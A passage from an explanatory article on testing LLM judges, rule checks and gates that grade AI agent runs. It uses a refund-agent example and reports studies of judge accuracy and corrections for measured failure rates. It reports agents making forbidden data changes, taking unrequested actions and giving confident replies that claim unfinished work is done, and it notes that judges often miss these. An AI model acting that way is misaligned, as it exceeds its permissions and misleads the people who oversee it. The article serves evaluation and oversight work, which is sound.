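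The AUROCs avoid this problem, and on the judge's set the classifier's is still higher, at 0.834 compared with 0.640 for the judge. The classifier also takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge, so it could quickly select runs for a closer check.

### Four graders on the same runs

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, for 2,160 runs in total. Four graders scored every run. They were the benchmark's own check, a GPT-4.1 mini judge that read the conversation and tool calls, the same judge with the policy added, and a rule that compares two facts:

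| | The agent changed data | The agent changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The task calls for a change** | Pass | Fail: missed action |
| **The task calls for no change** | Fail: forbidden write | Pass: correct refusal |

When the judge without the policy scored a run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of runs. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed. Running this judge a second time would therefore rarely expose its mistakes.

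Two people then labelled 120 of the runs. They found 11 forbidden writes, such as cancelling a reservation that the policy did not allow the customer to cancel. The judge passed all 11 with or without the policy. In case the cause was its input, which left out parts of long conversations, Im repeated the test with complete transcripts and two stronger models:

| Grader | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) | Agreement with people on task success |
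|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 | 58% |
| Write rule | 0 | 2 | 77% |
| Benchmark | 0 | 9 | 82% |

The rule's perfect score on forbidden writes follows from how Im defined them. A run counted as a forbidden write if the annotators called the decision wrong and the agent had made a change the task did not call for. The rule tests directly for the second condition. It also uses the benchmark's information about whether a change is due, which the judges had to infer.

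The annotators found a wrong decision about changing data in 53 runs, and the rule caught 24 of them. In 25 of the 29 it missed, a change was due and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The rule would likewise pass a refund of 120 dollars when the customer was owed a different amount. A shop would also have to determine whether each customer is owed a refund before applying the rule, since two customers can make the same request and only one may be eligible.

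### What the policy does to a verdict

Adding the policy made almost no difference to the two weaker judges. GPT-5.6 Sol became much stricter. It caught every forbidden write but marked 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered fully correct as failures.

Some of those 40 verdicts may have been defensible. The annotators counted a run as compliant if its final state complied with the policy, even if the agent had made and corrected mistakes along the way. Under that rule, they could pass a corrupt success, such as a refund issued without an eligibility check, that a judge applying the policy literally would fail.

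The human annotators also found it hard to judge whether agents had complied with policy. They initially agreed on 65% of runs. After meeting to align their criteria, they agreed on 74%, but their kappa was only 0.31, compared with 0.69 for whether the agent had handled the task correctly. They settled the remaining disagreements by discussion. Labeling every run compliant would have matched their final labels about 69% of the time, and none of the four main graders matched them more often.

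Specific questions may help a judge more than the full policy does. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 graded agents against itemised rubrics. Two runs of the judge differed on 3.3% of 941 decisions, and each differed from a human's labels about as often. Yu and colleagues' judge in CXBench also applied specific rules and agreed well with an expert. These tasks differ too much from Im's to prove that the specific questions caused the difference in results.

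### Gates that read a shortened record

Im also tested gates, which are checks that run before the agent changes data. A GPT-4.1 mini verifier reads a summary of the conversation and accepts or rejects the proposed change. In the strictest setting, the agent gets two chances to revise a rejected change before the gate blocks it.

Without gates, the agents made forbidden writes in 11.1% of runs (19.3% on airline tasks and 0.8% on retail tasks). The gates did not significantly reduce this rate. With GPT-4.1 on retail tasks, the strictest setting turned 17 passes under the write rule into failures and 4 failures into passes, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

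The summary that the verifier read is a likely cause of these errors. It contained the last 20 messages, each cut to 800 characters, or only the last eight if the text was still too long. In one run, the order's status began at character 950 of a tool result, so the verifier never saw it. The verifier rejected a legitimate change five times, and the gate ended the conversation. In another run, the summary omitted the messages in which the customer had proved their identity, and the agent gave up after three rejections. The GPT-4.1 mini judge passed both runs.

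The 800-character limit affected 59% of tool results on retail tasks and 28% on airline tasks, which fits the worse results in retail. But Im traced the fault in only these two runs and did not measure how much of the overall effect it explains.

### Why planted faults were easier to find

These results seem to contradict Mohammadi's experiment, in which the step-checking judge caught every planted fault that left the reply unchanged. The experiments differ in several ways:

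| | Mohammadi | Advani | Im |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | One support desk with a fixed procedure | Conversations in three domains, plus AppWorld | Airline and retail conversations |
| Faults | One edit to a correct run | Agents' own failures | Agents' own failures |
| Instructions | Check each step against the procedure | Decide whether the agent completed the task | Pass or fail the run, with or without the policy |
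| Judges | Qwen2.5 14B | Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol |

Model strength probably doesn't explain the difference, because Mohammadi's judge had only 14 billion parameters, while the much larger Llama 3.3 70B did little better than guessing in Advani's test. The instructions probably matter more. Mohammadi's judge had a short procedure and a list of fault types, so it could compare each call with a known correct sequence. Advani's turn-by-turn prompt also asked for a step-by-step review, but it included no such procedure and barely helped.

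Planted faults also differ from real ones, and Mohammadi compares the two fairly directly. The same judge, with the same instructions, caught 44 of 50 planted cases in which the agent stopped early, but only 6 of 13 real ones. The planted runs ended with a holding message, a sign that the work was unfinished. In the real cases the judge missed, the agent's reply read as if the issue had been resolved, much like Advani's false successes.

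A judge with a near-perfect score on planted faults can check a run against a clear procedure and find a single visible deviation. That score doesn't measure how often the judge will catch an agent's own mistakes when the agent sounds confident.

### Newer models as judges

Recent models are good at judging finished answers, but tests on agent runs have given less reassuring results. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared ordinary judges with inexpensive models that only output probabilities. On the paired answers of JudgeBench, GPT-5.6 with reasoning picked the better answer 93% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 95% of the time. On JudgeBench and a similar set, when the worse answer included an added note to the evaluator, GPT-5.6 reversed 1.1% of its correct verdicts and Claude Opus 5.5 reversed 0.4%.

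*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on runs that look complete but do the wrong thing. People recorded themselves carrying out pairs of similar computer tasks, and the researchers swapped the instructions within each pair to create failures. In one example, the instruction is to put a triangle in a logo, but the person uses a pentagon and then does everything else as requested.

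On the harder half of the set, GPT-5.5 with tools for inspecting the run rejected 90% of bad runs and accepted 72% of valid ones. Qwen 3.6 27B, reading the run directly, rejected 62% of bad runs and accepted 94% of valid ones. The averages are close (81% and 78%), but a shop worried about wrong refunds would prefer the first judge. Claude Opus 4.7 passed a run that completed its task but also published a changelog nobody had requested.

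The newest judges may have become too ready to find fault. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, asked judges for the first mistake in runs of agents fixing software, with the option of answering that there was none:

| Judge | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs with no mistake found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8 of 10 | 1 of 47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 of 10 | 1 of 47 |
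| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 10 | 11 of 47 |
| o3 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, different format | 0 of 10 | 11 of 30 |
| A person, same format as Claude | 1 of 10 | 7 of 30 |

Ten successful runs is a small sample. Some of the flags may also be right, because an agent can make a mistake and then correct it.

Shen and colleagues also checked whether the step a judge named was where the agent lost the task. They restarted the agent many times from points throughout each failed run and measured V(hₜ), its chance of success when it continued from step t. The damage done by a step is the fall in that chance:

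Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

If the agent succeeds 60% of the time from just before step 12 and 10% of the time from just after it, step 12 was the main cause of the failure. The four OpenAI judges named a step 162 times. The chance of success did not fall at the named step in 107 of those cases, and only 7 answers identified the step with the largest fall. There was also no fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested for the human annotator, so reading a run may be a poor way to find the cause of a failure.

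### Length, invented tools and fixed sequences

KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, proposes tests for narrower weaknesses. Each takes a correct run, makes a worse copy, and asks the judge which of the two is better, in both orders. For the refund run, three of the nine tests could look like this:

| Weakness | Change to the copy | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for length | Repeats `lookup_order` several times | Share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer run |
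| Missing an invented tool | Adds a call to a tool that does not exist | Share of pairs in which the judge prefers the original |
| Missing a wrong argument | Changes the refund from 108 to 118 dollars | Share of pairs in which the judge prefers the original |

Repeating `issue_refund` in the length test would pay the customer twice, so the run would differ in more than length. The other six tests include removing a required argument, changing a tool's result and cutting the run short.

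KC reports no results for any of the nine. The only measurements are for text answers. In tests based on ten original answers per language, a 7-billion-parameter judge preferred a padded answer in 7.5% of English comparisons and 25% of Hindi ones. It is unclear how strongly judges prefer longer agent runs.

Judges can also rely too much on a reference sequence. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges' scores for planned tool calls with a program's scores. Without a reference, all six judges' average agreement with the program fell from about 90% on easy requests to 78–80% on hard ones. Letting one judge reason before answering changed its agreement by at most 0.3 percentage points.

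A reference helped some judges but lowered agreement by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both tended to mark down plans that did the same work in a different order. Such a judge might fail the returns agent for reading the policy before looking up the order. Gemini's agreement on medium and hard requests was the same when Verma and colleagues gave it a reference from an unrelated request, so the right reference was hardly helping it judge the plan. The program compares calls position by position, so it too penalises harmless reordering, and these figures may therefore understate the problem.

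Judges that read screenshots can rely too much on the last one. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes judges that rejected completed tasks because the evidence was on an earlier screen, or because the change, such as the deletion of a database item, never appeared on screen. If the task were to issue a refund, checking the payment records at the end of the run would supply the missing evidence.

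## Testing a judge and turning its verdicts into a score

Published error rates for judges vary so much between tasks that a shop can't assume any of them applies to its own refund runs. The shop has to test the judge on runs whose correct verdicts it already knows. It can get these by having people label real runs or by using a program to insert faults into correct ones.

### Labelled runs and inserted faults

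Labelled runs contain mistakes the agent actually made, in its own wording. The labellers should see the same material as the judge, so that disagreements come from how they interpret the run. But both can then miss a fault that the trace doesn't show, such as a failed payment to a customer. Letting people check the payment records for a few runs would test whether the trace is complete as well as whether the judge is accurate.

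Labelling is slow when faults are rare. If 5% of runs are faulty, people have to read about 1,000 runs to find 50 faulty ones. Mistakes in the labels also distort the judge's measured error rates, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. Suppose the labellers find all 50 faulty runs but also mark 2% of the 950 correct runs, or 19, as faulty. A perfect judge, which flags only the 50, will then seem to have missed 19 of 69 faulty runs. The paper gives a correction for known labelling error rates, but the correction assumes that the judge and the labellers make mistakes independently, which is doubtful if an agent's confident reply can mislead both.

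Inserted faults come with exact labels, and a program can produce 50 skipped eligibility checks in moments. Because each faulty run has a clean original, the tester can also calculate paired discrimination. As a control, Ghafouri added 60 copies with harmless edits, such as reordered fields or an extra zero after a decimal point. In the refund run, an equivalent edit would change 108 to 108.00. A judge that flagged these copies more often than the originals would be reacting to the editing itself, but the edits made little difference.

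Inserted faults can't show how often an agent makes each kind of mistake, and they may be easier to catch than real ones, as they were for Mohammadi's judge. It makes sense to use inserted faults for rare, serious errors and labelled runs for everything else.

### The measures

If a flag means that the judge considers a run faulty, the main measures are:

sensitivity = faulty runs flagged / all faulty runs

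false-alarm rate = correct runs flagged / all correct runs

precision = faulty runs flagged / all runs flagged

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. Cohen's kappa, as before, is agreement corrected for chance.

Many studies of agent judges treat a successful run as the positive case. In these studies, "precision" is the share of runs passed by the judge that actually succeeded, and a "false positive" is a failed run that the judge passed, which an inspector looking for faults would call a missed fault.

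### Tests against human labels

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of judges on agent runs. Agents based on four models attempted web tasks from five benchmarks, producing 1,302 runs. One of six experts labelled each run for success, side effects and pointless repetition. On a subset that two people labelled, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

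None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision in identifying successful runs. The best, based on GPT-4o, was correct on 69.8% of the runs it passed, and it passed 83.1% of the runs that had succeeded. In one misjudged run, the user asked the agent to buy cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

The judge's precision of 69.8% means that about 30% of the runs it passed were failures, not that it passed 30% of failed runs. If 30% of all runs were successes, which is close to the average of the published rates, the judge would have passed about 15% of the failures. Its precision is low partly because so many of the runs were failures.

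The benchmarks' own rules had the opposite weakness. Their precision was 83.8%, but they rejected 44% of the runs that experts considered successful, sometimes because an answer was a full sentence instead of just the name of a national park. This is compatible with Dong and colleagues' lower figure of 15.3%, which is the share of failure verdicts that were wrong. If 30% of runs succeed and the rules reject 44% of those, about 17% of the rules' failure verdicts will be wrong.

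Both kinds of error can change which agent appears better. On WebArena, the experts put the GPT-4o agent ahead, while the judge and the rules both favoured Qwen2.5-VL:

| Who measured success | GPT-4o agent | Qwen2.5-VL agent |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 42.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 50.0% | 52.6% |
| The benchmark's rules | 25.6% | 29.5% |

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* tested newer judges on 931 runs of agents operating phones. The runs came from six benchmarks and 59 apps, and 53% were successful. Two to four annotators labelled each run and then discussed their disagreements. Before discussion, pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time. The 30 judges came from six judging methods, with five models each.

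The judges' accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The most accurate judge was also one of the simplest, Gemini 3 Flash given the task, the list of actions and 48 screenshots. No method was the most accurate with every model, and the differences between the top judges were small enough to be due to chance.

Judges with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes. With GPT-5 mini, at least four of five methods misjudged 48 runs, and 30 of those were successes they rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL, the count was 78, and 71 of those were failures they accepted. When combining judges' votes, a developer can trade one kind of error for the other by changing how many votes a run needs to pass. Requiring three of six GPT-5 mini judges to vote for success passed about 12% of failed runs and rejected 7% of successful ones. Requiring five votes passed only about 4% of failed runs but rejected 33% of successful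 ones.

Testing judges on other people's tasks is still somewhat useful for choosing one. The judge that was most accurate on five of the benchmarks was, on average, 2.2 percentage points less accurate on the sixth than the best judge there.

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, ran a smaller study with tighter control over what people saw. The benchmark's agents use simulated phone apps through tool calls, so its runs are closer to the refund example. Three experts independently labelled 100 runs without knowing the judge's verdicts. They had the same instructions, success criteria and database changes as the judge, and the majority decided each label. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave these verdicts:

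| | Judge passes the run | Judge fails the run |
|---|---|---|
| **People pass the run** | 32 | 12 |
| **People fail the run** | 2 | 54 |

The judge caught 54 of the 56 runs that people failed, a sensitivity of 96%. It also failed 12 of the 44 runs that people passed, a false-alarm rate of 27%. Its precision is 54/66, or 82%, because people also failed 54 of the 66 runs it failed. The judge and people agreed on 86 of the 100 runs. People passed 44% of runs and the judge passed 34%, so chance would produce agreement on 0.44 × 0.34 + 0.56 × 0.66, or about 52%. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.71, compared with 0.78 between pairs of experts. With only 56 failed runs, the true sensitivity could be from about 88% to 99%.

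Kappa doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. The open-weight Qwen 3.5 397B had a higher kappa (0.74) than Claude and rejected only 3 of the 44 good runs, but it passed 10 of the 56 failed runs, while Claude passed 2. Ma and colleagues preferred Claude because they would rather underestimate an agent than overestimate it, and a shop worried about wrong refunds would probably agree.

A second judge in the same study checked whether the simulated user behaved plausibly. It agreed with a human labeller on 77% of runs, but its kappa was only 0.14. The labeller found fault with just 10 of the 100 simulated users, so a judge that passed every one would have agreed 90% of the time. This judge caught 4 of the 10 and wrongly flagged 17 others.

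### When faults are rare

Test sets usually contain far more faults than live traffic. Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate don't depend on the share of faulty runs, but precision does:

precision = (sensitivity × fault rate) / (sensitivity × fault rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − fault rate))

Take 1,000 refund runs, of which 50 are faulty, and apply the rates of Mohammadi's two main judges:

| | Reply-only judge | Step-checking judge |
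|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.3% | 85.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 33% | 3.62% |
| Faulty runs flagged, of 50 | 30.7 | 42.8 |
| Correct runs flagged, of 950 | 313.5 | 34.4 |
| Precision | 9% | 55% |

Someone who reviewed the reply-only judge's flags would read 344 runs to find 31 faults. That is about 9%, only slightly better than the 5% they would expect from picking runs at random.

The 3.62% is the upper limit on the false-alarm rate of the step-checking judge, which raised no false alarms in the test. Its precision could therefore be anywhere from 55% to 100%. To be confident of 90% precision at this fault rate, a tester would need about 740 clean runs with no false alarms.

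Ghafouri calculated that 63% of her strongest judge's warnings would be right if 5% of runs were faulty, and 25% if only 1% were. *AgentRewardBench* found that when GPT-4o mini looked for side effects, at most 7.2% of its flags were right, whichever view of the web page it received.

### Correcting a measured failure rate

A judge's flags also give a biased estimate of how often the agent fails, because they include false alarms and leave out missed faults:

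flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the same relationship and solves it for the true rate. In terms of flags, the result is:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the judge flags 20% of runs and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Its false-alarm rate is then 10%, so the estimated true rate of faulty runs is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 14.3%. As a check, in 1,000 runs the judge would flag about 114 of the 143 faulty ones and about 86 of the 857 correct ones, for a total of 200, or 20%.

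This formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978 and comes from research on medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that accounts for errors in the judge's estimated rates. If the 20% comes from 1,000 runs, and the judge's rates come from 100 labelled faulty runs and 100 labelled correct ones, the 95% interval is about 5% to 22%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. Following the paper's rule for dividing up the labelling would mean labelling nearly three correct runs for every faulty one.

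The correction assumes that the labels are right and that the judge has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate on the new runs as on the labelled ones. The share of faulty runs can differ between the two sets, so it is fine if half of the labelled runs are faulty. But the mix of faults matters, because a judge that catches nearly every skipped check but few invented promises will have a lower overall sensitivity if invented promises make up a larger share of the faults.

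An update to the agent can break the assumption. Suppose the new version fails in 20% of runs but words its replies more confidently, and the judge's sensitivity drops from 80% to 60%. The judge will flag 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 20% of runs. With the old sensitivity, the formula will again give 14.3%, so the shop will not see that failures have increased.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case with real data, in which two judges graded biology answers from two models. The judges' sensitivity minus their false-alarm rate was 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers, but 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen 2.5's. Applying one model's error rates to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends checking sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate for each model before comparing them.

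The correction divides by the same difference, so a small difference magnifies every error. For the reply-only judge the difference is 0.28, so an error of one percentage point in its false-alarm rate changes the estimated failure rate by more than three percentage points.

Sometimes the formula gives no usable answer. If the judge flags 8% of runs but has a false-alarm rate of 10%, the estimate is negative. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an extreme case at their company, whose agent takes food and drink orders. The company's automatic gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which people found 23 distinct defects. The gate's measured sensitivity and false-alarm rate were both zero, so the formula divides zero by zero.

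Sometimes skipping the correction and having people label a random sample works better. Lee and colleagues show that, for the same number of human labels, a corrected judge gives a more precise failure rate than the random sample only if the judge is accurate enough. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% when half of all runs fail, and about 96% when 5% do. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough. A less accurate judge can still help find individual faults.

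### Averaging and gating

Scoring a run with a rubric produces several verdicts, which the shop has to combine into one result. Suppose the return window has closed and `check_eligibility` returns "not eligible", but the agent refunds the customer anyway and describes the refund accurately and politely. In another run, the agent handles an eligible order correctly but sends a curt, confusing reply.

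| | Forbidden refund | Correct refund, poor reply |
|---|---|---|
| Policy allows the action | 0 | 1 |
| Right order and account | 1 | 1 |
| Accurate reply | 1 | 1 |
| Clear, polite reply | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gate on the first three | Fail | Pass |

Averaging rates the two runs as equally good because the pleasant reply offsets the forbidden refund. A gate fails a run if any essential item fails, regardless of the other scores. The shop can then use the remaining items to compare the runs that pass. τ-bench's score is also a gate because it is the product of two pass-or-fail results.

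Models can rank differently under a pass/fail gate than under partial credit. Ma and colleagues score each run both ways, with a gate of five criteria and partial credit for how closely the final data match the expected data. GPT-5.4 had a higher partial-credit score than Claude Opus 4.5 (0.865 versus 0.848) but passed the gate less often (41.5% versus 48.8%). About half of the runs with a partial-credit score of at least 0.8 failed the gate, mostly because the agent had missed an instruction, got a fact wrong or made an extra change.

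Each added gate also makes it more likely that a judge's error will fail a correct run. If each of five gates wrongly fails 3% of correct runs, and the errors are independent, about 14% of correct runs (1 − 0.97⁵) will fail. It is therefore best to gate only on what would make a run unacceptable, and to check those items with a rule instead of the judge where possible.

The gate also has to use the judge's verdicts. Zhang and colleagues found that their judge had often detected the defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about order confirmations or the contents of the cart. But its rubric covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so the judge recorded 113 of those 114 under brand voice. The gate did not use the rubric at all and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

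### Repeated runs

To measure how consistently an agent succeeds, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of a task. If each run succeeds 90% of the time and the runs are independent, then

pass^4 = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

(The similarly named pass@k is the chance of at least one success, which here is 99.99% for four runs. It suits a developer who can pick the best of several attempts, but a customer gets only one.)

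With n recorded runs of a task, c of them successful, the usual estimate is

pass^k = (c choose k) / (n choose k)

The estimate is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten runs, 126 of the 210 groups of four qualify, so the estimate is 60%. The shop then averages the estimates over its tasks.

Raising an agent's overall success rate to the fourth power underestimates its pass^4, the chance that it succeeds on a task four times in a row, when some tasks are harder than others. If the agent always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, its average and its pass^4 are both 90%. Real agents fall between this case and one where all tasks are equally hard. In Cao and colleagues' study, GPT-5's clean success rate of 58% on retail tasks would give a pass^4 of 11% if all tasks were equally hard, but the measured figure was 24%.

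Judge errors also build up over repeated runs. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time and the judge has the 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity from before, the judge passes 83% of runs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2). If tasks are equally hard and errors are independent, the measured pass^4 would be about 47% instead of 66%.

### The order of checks

Before release, the shop can write test requests for which it knows the correct end state. Rule-based checks should run first because they cost little to run and are consistent. They can confirm that the trace is complete, that the payment records are right and that the eligibility check came before the refund. The judge then assesses what rules can't check, such as whether the reply is misleading. People review the cases where the rules' and judge's results conflict or the judge returns "unresolved", along with a random sample of the rest.

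Ghafouri's results support using both rules and judges, although she didn't test the order. These are the shares of inserted faults that each caught:

| Fault | Rule-based checker | Majority of six judges |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check | 100% | 95% |
| Wrong clinical code | 0% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Misreported value | 70% | 35% |
| All eight fault types | 71% | 87% |

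Together they caught 97%. Their false-alarm rate is less clear, because Ghafouri had used the checker to select the correct runs, so the checker could not raise a false alarm on any of them.

In live use, nobody has written down the right answer for each new customer, but many rules still work without one. A program can read the price and the fee, calculate the refund of 108 dollars, and block any refund that is a different amount or lacks an eligibility check. The judge can read the run afterwards, when a few seconds' delay doesn't matter.

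The random sample has to include runs that every check passed, because reviewing only flagged runs can't reveal the faulty runs the judge misses. In the example with 1,000 runs, the step-checking judge passes about 923, of which 7 are faulty. A random sample of 100 of these has about a 45% chance of containing no faulty runs. With a sample of 300, the chance falls to about 6%.

The sample also gives a failure rate that doesn't depend on the judge's error rates. Suppose people confirm 43 faults among the flagged runs and find 2 in a random sample of 300 of the 923 runs that passed. The estimated total is 43 + 2 × 923/300, or about 49 faults in 1,000 runs. If the shop also uses a text classifier to pick likely false successes for review, it should count those runs separately, because they are not a random sample.

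The shop can use the labels from these reviews to update its estimates of the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, as long as it corrects for reviewers having read a larger share of the flagged runs than of the others. It should repeat the full test whenever it changes the agent, the judge's model or prompt, or the software that runs the judge.
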